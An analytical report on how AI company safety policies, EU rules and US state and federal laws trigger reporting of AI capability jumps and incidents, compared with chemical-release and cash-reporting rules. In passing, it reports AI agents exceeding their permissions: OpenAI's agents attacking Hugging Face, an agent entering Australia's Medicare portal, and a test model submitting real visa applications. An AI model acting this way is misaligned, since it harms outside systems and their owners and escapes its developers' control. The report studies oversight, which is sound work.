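The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety policy gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of substantial acceleration, which an outsider could at least have tried to check. The September version gives no number for substantial acceleration.

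### How Anthropic came to declare its threshold met

Anthropic's threshold has been tested most publicly. Its August report put the acceleration at less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated that figures in the unredacted version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

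The difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. The 95% interval around METR's later estimate of 1.9 includes 2. A company that acted when it could not rule out a doubling would act on that estimate, while one that required a demonstrated doubling would wait until the lower end of the interval passed 2. Anthropic's policy does not specify how certain the company must be of a doubling before it acts.

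METR was more confident about the cause. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, and Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If that is right, the speed-up easily meets Anthropic's requirement that AI be a plausible and substantial cause. But outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

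In its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, Anthropic gave rising estimates of the speed-up during the autumn. thezvi cites at least 1.5-fold in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7-fold in a later one for a Haiku model. Then the conclusion changed within days:

- On 2 November, in an amended prospectus for its sale of shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
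- On 5 November, METR published its estimate. The next day Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.
- On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
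- On 10 November, in a further amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out. The system card covers one model, while Anthropic based the later decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The policy allows this, since an expected doubling counts. This is sensible because by the time an acceleration shows up in test scores, the research that caused it is already finished. In the prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

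A decision based on forecasts is also harder to check. Anthropic has not identified the future models it had in mind or published how much acceleration it expects from them. METR said redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. A company could declare the threshold met early out of caution, or delay the declaration by forecasting a slowdown, and outsiders would have little basis for objecting to either.

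### Tests, safeguards and notices have different triggers

Even when a developer declares that a threshold has been crossed, the automatic consequences are limited. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that reaching the automated-research threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap. These include ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development, which AI systems would search for signs of trouble. Another goal was to have an internal method, at least as effective as the company's public reward programme, for finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached that goal on 6 October, a month before it declared the threshold met.

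Anthropic promises to delay development at the threshold if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or if all its close competitors have stronger protections. Otherwise, a pause is optional. Anthropic's chief executive described some voluntary steps on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the company postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks and now does not use any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. The 14-day rule applies to any advance, however small, so it does not require an estimate of the trend.

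At OpenAI, a High rating requires safeguards before deployment, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. A test result can therefore restrict work inside the company before there is a product to release.

Anthropic has a separate trigger for public notice. It has 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that an internally deployed model could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it has analysed publicly. Because the 30 days start at the determination, a slow decision delays the notice. If Anthropic sees no such increase in risk, the public may have to wait for the next Risk Report. Reports can be six months apart, and each can have a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication, so a model deployed internally just after the cutoff could go unreported for about seven months.

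It is also unclear whether the November declaration started the 30-day clock, because the clock depends on a particular model and Anthropic's declaration concerned its rate of progress. Zinner found no announcement on the company's news or policy pages two days later. Investors and the public learned of the declaration from the same prospectus. McCandlish had promised to report within weeks on where the company stood, but a company that was not selling shares might not have had reason to disclose the decision so soon.

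The same problem affects outside review. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. If the pace has crossed the threshold but no single model has, the company could argue that the requirement does not yet apply, though it had already invited METR to act as an outside reviewer.

None of these triggers automatically leads to a report to government. Anthropic's policy does not require one at the automated-research threshold, and the company covers additional legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places external reporting under its procedure for critical safety incidents, so the trigger is an event. Google DeepMind aims to inform the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the company's critical levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk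 to public safety. A model with the same dangerous capability would not meet that condition if the company considered its safeguards adequate.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra in 2026 shows how much warning the public gets from a company's own policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has Critical cyber capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a broad goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

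| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability | OpenAI |
| 7 August | OpenAI published that conclusion | The public |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning | The public |
| 1 September | OpenAI designated Astra as Critical | The public |
| 3 September | OpenAI began the rollout with selected organisations | The first customers |

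The public therefore had 27 days' notice before the rollout began. If OpenAI had waited until it was ready to make the designation, the notice would have been two days. OpenAI gave the longer notice by publishing on the weaker standard of "cannot rule out", which risks a false alarm but is much more useful to someone who has to patch a network.

OpenAI published the conclusion the day after reaching it, but it had probably been collecting evidence for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates the preliminary evidence about Astra, and an attack by the company's own agents on the AI company Hugging Face, to "the past several weeks". A reporting period that started at the conclusion of 6 August would leave out the time since the first worrying test result. The dates in the table also do not show whether OpenAI had told any government earlier.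 An agency that relied on public statements would have found out at the same time as potential attackers.

The August notice did not establish that Astra was a jump, because Critical is a fixed level of capability that a model can reach by steady progress. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026, so going from High to Critical took about seven months. Without a forecast made in February, nobody can say whether that was faster than OpenAI expected. Astra scored near the trend on Epoch AI's general index, but its cyber capability could still have jumped.

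Critical is also the highest level in the framework. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) links to its 17 November report on the launch of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI would still have to test such a model, but it could not assign it a level above Critical, even if the model's cyber capability were far beyond the first Astra's.

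## What do laws and government orders require developers to report today?

Company policies leave most reporting decisions to the company, so a government needs a law to be sure of hearing about a jump. As of December 2026, none of the main American and European rules requires a developer to report a jump as such, though several would reveal part of one.

A hypothetical case can show what each of these rules requires. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January 2027 that took 5 × 10^28 FLOP to train, about ten times what the trend implied, and that scores far above the developer's forecast. The developer uses the model in its own research for four months, then releases it. Nobody is hurt, nobody steals the weights, and the developer never loses control of the model.

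### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, created the first general reporting duty for large AI models in the United States. The duty was triggered by the level of compute used in training. A company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about the work, how it protected the weights and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Companies also had to report computing clusters large enough for such training, according to Mobile World Live's *US sets AI safety test rules*.

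Reports began in January 2024. Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024) says that test results were due before a model's public release and that a department spokesperson declined to name the companies covered. The order set no fixed reporting schedule and no penalty of its own. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president certain powers over industry. Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

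Under this order, Commerce would have known about the January model before its training ended, because developers had to report planned runs. The developer would not have had to report that the run was far above trend, but Commerce could probably have worked that out from the reports of every company above the threshold. It had little chance to do so, because by Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, which came out a month after the order was revoked.

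The order is no longer in force, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that Illinois uses the same 10^26 threshold, as do California and New York. The order required developers to report training runs above that threshold, whereas the state laws use it only to help determine which companies have duties. The urgent reports those laws require are about accidents.

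### The European Union

The EU still has a reporting requirement like the old American one. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the developer learns that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice should normally arrive before training ends. A developer can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or number of users.

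Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

The developer of the January model would have to send a notice, but so would every other frontier developer. A training run exactly on trend would use about 500 times as much compute as the EU threshold, and the January model about 5,000 times as much.

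A jump that comes from post-training may not require a new notice. Under the Commission's guidelines, anything a developer does to its own model after the main pre-training run is part of that model's lifecycle. A company that made a large advance by applying more reinforcement learning to an existing base model could therefore argue that it had already notified the Commission about that model.

The Act also requires reports of serious incidents. Its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can use to demonstrate compliance, sets the deadlines for a first report to the Commission's AI Office:

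| Incident | Time after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

None of these covers a jump that harms nobody. Two other parts of the Code come closer. Signatories must estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and the estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. This gives the AI Office a written forecast, which the American rules do not require. But if a model arrives two years early, the forecast error alone does not trigger a separate reporting deadline.

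Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They must update it if their case that the risk is acceptable no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have materially changed what the model can do. This is close to a change trigger, but a departure from the forecast doesn't require an update unless it also undermines the safety case. For the January model, the first such report would be due on release, after four months of internal use.

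### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the first of three similar state laws. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer must report any of four "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it:

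- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

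If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. It is unclear whether the second kind of incident requires harm on that scale or also includes smaller harm from the same source.

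The January model fits none of the four descriptions. Even a theft of its weights would not have to be reported under the first description unless somebody was injured. The law's protections for employees who raise concerns also cover thefts that damage property, but the reporting duty does not.

The emergence of a capability does not by itself trigger a report under the California law. Only deception can trigger one without any harm having occurred, and a very capable model need not deceive anyone. Yet in giving its reasons for the law, the Legislature wrote that prompt incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public.

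The first big test of these reporting rules was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. California officials said the attack fell below the mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. GovAI observes that the public has learned of recent incidents from independent research, government evaluators, the victims and AI companies' own disclosures, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting duties.

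California has slower channels that could reveal a jump. A large frontier developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. If the company with the January model had sent a summary on 31 December, the next would be due at the end of March, about two months before release. That summary would cover catastrophic risk rather than the model's distance from the trend, so a company that found no serious risk could leave the jump unexplained.

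The next reporting requirement applies at release, when a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. The law does not count internal use, or access given to outsiders mainly for testing, as deployment. The public would therefore have no right to a report on the January model until May. Even then, the company could redact trade secrets and sensitive security information.

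SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company defines dangerous capability thresholds and how it decides when a model has changed enough to need new disclosures. Because developers must follow their frameworks, California could fine one that promised in its framework to report any model that was six months ahead of the developer's forecast and then failed to do so. The law doesn't require developers to make such a promise, and a developer could drop it by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

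Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can warn the state attorney general or a federal authority before an accident happens. The law protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not require them to report the danger, however, and an engineer with a different job may not be protected.

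The civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. It applies only to large frontier developers, though smaller ones must also report incidents. A well-funded newcomer with little revenue could train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, fail to report an incident and face no civil penalty under this provision. Newcomers are among the companies most likely to make an unexpectedly large jump.

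A jump can also fall outside the law because the model used too little compute. GPT-5 is probably an example, since Epoch AI estimates that it used less than 10^26 FLOP, which would put it below California's threshold for a frontier model. OpenAI would still have duties because of its larger models, but the state would encourage, not require, it to report an incident with GPT-5.

California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. It lists fuller incident reporting and a response to AI that automates its own research among California's remaining tasks.

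### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. Both copy California's compute threshold and its four types of reportable incident almost word for word. The main differences are in the reporting deadline, who receives the report and the penalty.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
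|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting clock | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
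| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |

The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the deadline's length. Suppose a developer's staff find strange log entries on 1 March 2027. By 4 March they have good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and on 20 March they confirm it. Illinois would require a report by 7 March. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the report due on 4 April, four weeks after the Illinois deadline. New York's wording gives two starting points joined by "or" and does not specify which one governs. A developer might argue for the later one, though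 a regulator would presumably insist on the earlier.

New York opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January to sign up, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Developers will tell the new state office, DIGIT, who owns them and whom to contact, but the statute does not require a list of models, their compute or their test scores. A developer has to renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information in it changes materially, but the January model would not by itself change any of that information.

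Illinois goes further on verification. From 2028, large developers must publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and checks whether the company has followed the law's transparency requirements. An audit could reveal that a company ignored its own threshold for a dangerous capability. But an annual audit would rarely give early warning, and the auditor is required to judge compliance, not how surprising a model was.

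The two new laws therefore lead to the same result as California's for the January model. Their shorter reporting deadlines apply only if there is an incident. The first notice any state received would probably be in a quarterly summary.

### Federal action in 2026

The federal government has no comparable statute. According to a September Reuters explainer carried by CNA, developers have no broad legal duty to publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that have not already caused concrete harm. More general rules cover a few cases. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice to people whose personal data have been exposed. Neither rule applies just because a model turns out to be much better than expected.

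In the spring, Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary reporting system for advanced AI releases, because he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the White House issued a slimmed-down order a few weeks later, in June. That order provides for a classified capability benchmark. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. But the public can't know when a model has crossed the threshold, and a developer can hardly organise its reporting around one it isn't allowed to see.

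The federal framework for advanced models has a similar problem. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House planned to keep it private, and the companies consulted on it were essentially relying on memory. It had no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as the Hugging Face attack.

A House bill of 25 June comes closest to requiring developers to report a jump. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of discovery. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) explains that Commerce would choose the models covered and develop the thresholds with developers and other experts. Commerce would have 48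 hours to pass the most serious reports to congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs.

This trigger would be based on capability, so it would not require an accident. If the January model could break into well-defended networks, its developer would have to report that in January rather than at release in May. Much would depend on Commerce's thresholds. A developer would have to report a model that reached a dangerous level even if it did so on schedule, but not one that was two years ahead of its forecast in mathematics if it fell outside every category of danger.

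Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would separately have to report an "imminent enumerated risk" within 72 hours, which would give the government a source other than the company's own managers. The bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting, so federal reports could replace those a state would otherwise receive.

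The most forceful federal demand came in October. On 4 October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The Force responded that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this a critical national security duty, not an option, and warned that it would not tolerate late reports. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* notes that the statement named no penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, citing an Anadolu Agency report, says it was unclear how the government would monitor compliance.

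The statement probably did not create an enforceable duty. At its first formal meeting, the Force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published explicitly voluntary practices for incident response, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). On 17 October, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting as something the Force was considering (MeriTalk, 2026), which suggests that companies did not yet have a clear legal duty to report.

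A developer might comply anyway, because the same administration had forced Anthropic to cut off access to one of its most advanced models in June. Read literally, "immediately" is a shorter deadline than any in the state laws. But the demand concerns incidents, so the developer of the January model would have nothing to disclose.

The Force has 120 days to submit its recommendations, until around 1 February 2027. They could also affect the state duties, because all three states allow a developer to meet the incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits, and New York requires copies of the reports.

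Nothing had replaced this arrangement by the end of November. Tam's *United States* described federal safeguards as largely voluntary and the mandatory proposals in Congress as not yet law. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and many voters told pollsters that AI had influenced their choice. The shape of any AI legislation was still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdictions, and states may act before Congress does.

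### The Medicare portal case

A reporting trigger based on incidents can catch events that one based on jumps would miss. In June 2026, an AI agent gained access to an online portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, and Australia was notified in September.

An event trigger that covered any unauthorised access to an outside computer system would apply to this case, however capable the agent was. A change trigger probably would not, because an ordinary model that is on trend can get into a portal if the portal is poorly protected or the model's developer gives it too much freedom. The model that submitted the visa applications needed no exceptional skill. It was supposed to fill in a practice form, and when that failed to load, it found the real one.

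In this case, at least a month passed between access and discovery, and a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. Such a deadline can limit only the time between discovery and notice. A developer with 72 hours to report could have met the deadline with a September notice only if the discovery came in the last three days of August. With 15 days, the discovery could have come as early as 17 August.

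However, the state laws might not have required a report even if all three had been in force. Access to a portal does not in itself cause death or injury, and it falls far short of a catastrophe that harms 50 people or costs $1 billion. It would count under the deception provision only if the agent had deceived its own developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The same is true of the visa applications. The incidents that led the White House to demand immediate reports may therefore fall below the threshold of every state law on the subject.

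Australia is also not among the required recipients. The state laws require developers to report to state offices, which may forward the reports to other parts of government, but they do not require developers to notify the victim or a foreign government. A victim that runs its own network needs the information sooner than an emergency office in California does, because the victim has to fix the vulnerability and find out what the agent accessed.

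### Which triggers would catch the January model?

The largest gap is in reporting triggered by a change. A developer may have to report a very large training run, a dangerous capability or an accident, but none of these governments requires it to report promptly that a model has far exceeded its forecast.

| Kind of trigger | Rules | Would the January model be reported? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
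| Level, compute | Executive Order 14110 (revoked); EU AI Act | Yes, before training ends | An ordinary frontier run leads to the same notice |
| Level, capability | House bill of 25 June (not law) | Within seven days, if a capability counts as dangerous | A surprising but apparently harmless advance is left out |
| Event | California; New York and Illinois from January 2027; EU incident rules; the Force's October demand | No | Nothing has gone wrong |
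| Fixed schedule | State summaries on internal use | Possibly, up to about three months later | The summary covers risk, not the size of the change |
| Release | State transparency reports; EU model reports | Yes, in May | Four months of internal use come first |
| Change | None in force; updates to EU model reports come closest | Not promptly | A missed forecast does not start a clock |

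## How do other industries' reporting rules based on quantities work?

Chemical plants and banks have reported based on quantities for decades, so their experience gives some idea of how well such triggers work over time. The American rule on chemical releases also includes a trigger based on change, which the AI laws lack.

| | Hazardous releases (US) | Cash transactions (US) | Chemicals with weapons uses (treaty) |
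|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Pounds, different for each substance | More than $10,000 | 1 kg to 30 tonnes for the main groups |
| Added up over | Any 24 hours | One business day | A calendar year |
| Deadline | Immediately | 15 days | Before the year starts and again after it ends |
| Recipient | National Response Center, plus state and local emergency bodies | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), through national governments |

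### Chemical releases

The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), better known as the Superfund law, covers spills and other releases of hazardous substances in the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency sets a reportable quantity in pounds for each substance, generally lower for more hazardous ones. If a ship or facility releases that amount or more in any 24-hour period, the person in charge must immediately call the National Response Center, a federal emergency line. Releases allowed by a federal permit are exempt.

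The time limit for reporting starts when the person in charge knows of the release, according to EPA's *Multiple Releases During 24-Hour Period*. If a tank leaks on Friday and nobody notices until Monday, the call is due on Monday. Slow discovery therefore delays the report, as in the Medicare portal case.

When a plant spills a mixture of known composition, it compares the amount of each hazardous ingredient with that ingredient's own reportable quantity, according to *What must be reported to the National Response Center* (2024), a guide by the compliance company J. J. Keller. For example, if a plant spills 500 pounds of a mixture of chemicals A and B, with reportable quantities of 10 and 1,000 pounds, it compares the amount of A spilled with 10 pounds and the amount of B with 1,000 pounds.

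| Share of A in the mixture | A released | B released | Report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 pounds | 490 pounds | Yes, because of A |
| 1.5% | 7.5 pounds | 492.5 pounds | No |

In the second case, the spill contains 75% of the limit for A and 49% of the limit for B. If the rule added these percentages, the total would be 124% and the plant would have to report the spill. Comparing each chemical with its own limit is simpler, but the plant then doesn't have to report a spill that is just below both limits. Anyone writing a capability-based rule for AI would face the same choice about a model just below the danger level in two fields.

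The 24-hour window also misses slow leaks. A plant that lost 9 pounds of chemical A every day would never reach the limit, even though it would lose nearly 3,300 pounds a year. A short window makes sense for an emergency line, which is meant to get help to people near a sudden release. Some plants also file yearly totals for a national inventory of toxic releases, where a slow leak is more likely to show up.

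### The change trigger for continuous releases

Some plants release hazardous substances every day as part of their normal work. A plant that emitted between 40 and 120 pounds of chemical A a day would have to call every day under the basic rule. Since 1990, such a plant has been able to use a reduced procedure, which exists to cut unnecessary notices, according to *Continuous Release Reporting*. eCFR's *Continuous releases*, the current text of the regulation, sets out the steps:

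1. The plant establishes that the release is continuous and stable, using data, engineering estimates or professional judgement, and calls the National Response Center.
2. Within 30 days, it sends EPA the normal range, meaning the lowest and highest amounts released in any 24 hours of normal operation over the past year. It also describes the sources of the release and any nearby schools, hospitals or wetlands.
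3. A year later, it sends one follow-up. After that, it reviews the figures annually and reports changes.
4. If the amount released in any 24 hours exceeds the top of the range, the plant calls the National Response Center as soon as the person in charge knows.

State and local emergency bodies also get notices. EPA's *Exceeding "continuous release" amounts* explains that a plant reports a release above the range the same way it would report a one-off release.

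Congress called such a rise a "statistically significant increase" in the statute, but EPA (1990) defined the phrase as any amount above the top of the range, which requires no statistical test. If the top of the range is 120 pounds, a release of 121 pounds would need a call, while a rise from 40 pounds one day to 120 the next would not. The rule is crude, but a shift supervisor can apply it without a statistician.

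The procedure also produces a tolerable number of false alarms. Suppose daily releases vary at random, nothing at the plant changes, and the top of the range is the highest of the past 365 days. The chance that any given day in the next year exceeds it is 1 in 366, so the plant should expect to make about one call a year, instead of the 365 it would have to make without the procedure. It has an even chance of making none, because the highest of all 730 days is equally likely to fall in either year.

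A plant can raise its normal range if its operations change. It first has to report at least one increase and tell the National Response Center about the new range. It then has 30 days to explain the change to EPA in writing and show that the release is still stable. Repeated increases could hide a lasting rise, just as frequently refitting an AI trend line can. The rule doesn't prevent this or require EPA to approve the new range first, but it does create a dated record of each change and the reason for it.

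The regulation closes other gaps too. If the source or composition of a release changes, it counts as a new release and has to qualify from the beginning. A company with several neighbouring plants can count their releases separately or together, but it has to use the same method to establish that a release is continuous and to decide whether it has increased. A plant that breaks the rules can face penalties. It also loses the reduced procedure for that release and would then have to call every day.

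Checking relies heavily on the plant's own supporting records. The plant must keep them for a year and show them to EPA on request, so an inspector who arrives two years later may find few records left.

The baseline works only because the releases are steady. Training compute is growing 5× a year, so nearly every new record would exceed a range based on the previous year. A similar rule for AI would need a range that rises with the expected trend, which would reopen the disputes about how fast that trend is rising.

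### Cash transactions above $10,000

A US bank, casino or money transmitter must file a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. The report identifies the person who carried out the transaction and anyone they acted for. It goes to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, where police and other investigators can search for it.

The financial institution has to add up transactions that it knows are by or for the same person. It counts cash paid in separately from cash taken out:

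- A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch and $5,000 at another on the same day has paid in $11,000, so the bank files a report.
- A customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 has exceeded neither total.
- A customer who deposits $6,000 on Monday and $5,000 on Tuesday has not exceeded the daily limit. But if the bank suspects that the customer split the money to avoid a report, it has to file a suspicious activity report.

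Splitting transactions to avoid a report is called structuring, and it is a federal crime. Treasury added the rules on linked payments in 1987 to counter it. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected cases of structuring every year from 2019 to 2023. Because these cases are only suspected, the count doesn't establish how much structuring took place or how much went unnoticed.

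Attempts to evade the rule can be useful to investigators. Many officials told GAO that the cash-reporting threshold pushes criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect by other means. A well-known threshold can therefore help even when few guilty people cross it, provided someone monitors activity just below it. Under an AI law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, someone would similarly need to watch for companies that repeatedly stop training at 9 × 10^25.

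The rule produces many reports about lawful business. Financial institutions filed 20.9 million reports in the 2023 fiscal year, up from 12.9 million in 2002. They filed roughly 167 million over the ten years to 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement had opened about 5.4% of these through FinCEN's portal. After adding the available records from agencies' own systems, GAO found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023 alone.

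These figures measure use imperfectly, because an investigator can read part of a report on the search screen without opening it, or download thousands of reports without reading any. A database can be valuable even if nobody opens most of its entries, since nobody knows in advance which names will matter. In GAO's survey, 91% of law enforcement agencies considered the reports important to investigations or prosecutions, but 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports. Those reports depend on a bank's judgement, much as rules on suspicious drug orders depend on a wholesaler's.

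There is less evidence of results. Between 2020 and 2022, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service traced about 35 cases a year to cash reports, or roughly one for every half a million reports filed. Few other agencies keep such records, so the true number is probably higher, perhaps much higher.

The size of a transaction only weakly predicts whether an agency will open the report. In 2023, agencies opened 3.4% of the reports for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of those for less. The type of business mattered more. Among reports filed since 2019, agencies opened nearly 10% of those from money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, but under 3% of those from banks. Reports about petrol stations and grocery shops, which handle a lot of cash for ordinary reasons, attracted less interest than average.

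Banks can exempt some customers, which should reduce unnecessary reports, but many banks don't use the exemptions. Representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that exemptions take longer, cost more and carry a greater risk of breaking the rules than filing reports does. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 a report, or $71 million for the reports filed in 2023. Some banks put the cost at $10 to $81 a report, which would total between $209 million and $1.7 billion if every institution had the same costs. FinCEN and the banks both have an interest in their figures, and a handful of interviews is too few to establish the average.

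AI developers would never file on this scale, because only a few companies train frontier models. But they may still file unnecessary reports to protect themselves, since a cautious legal department may prefer sending a vague notice to having to defend a decision not to report.

### A limit that nobody updated

The $10,000 limit dates from 1972. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and GAO calculated that an adjusted limit would have cut reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a limit of $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports in 2023.

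GAO's 1994 testimony, *Money Laundering*, already argued for fewer reports. Congress told the Treasury to review the reporting limit by January 2022, but the Treasury had not published its review by July 2024. Reducing the number of reports is difficult partly because investigators don't want to lose information. In GAO's survey, 76% of agencies thought a higher limit would hurt their ability to fight crime, and 52% thought a lower one would help.

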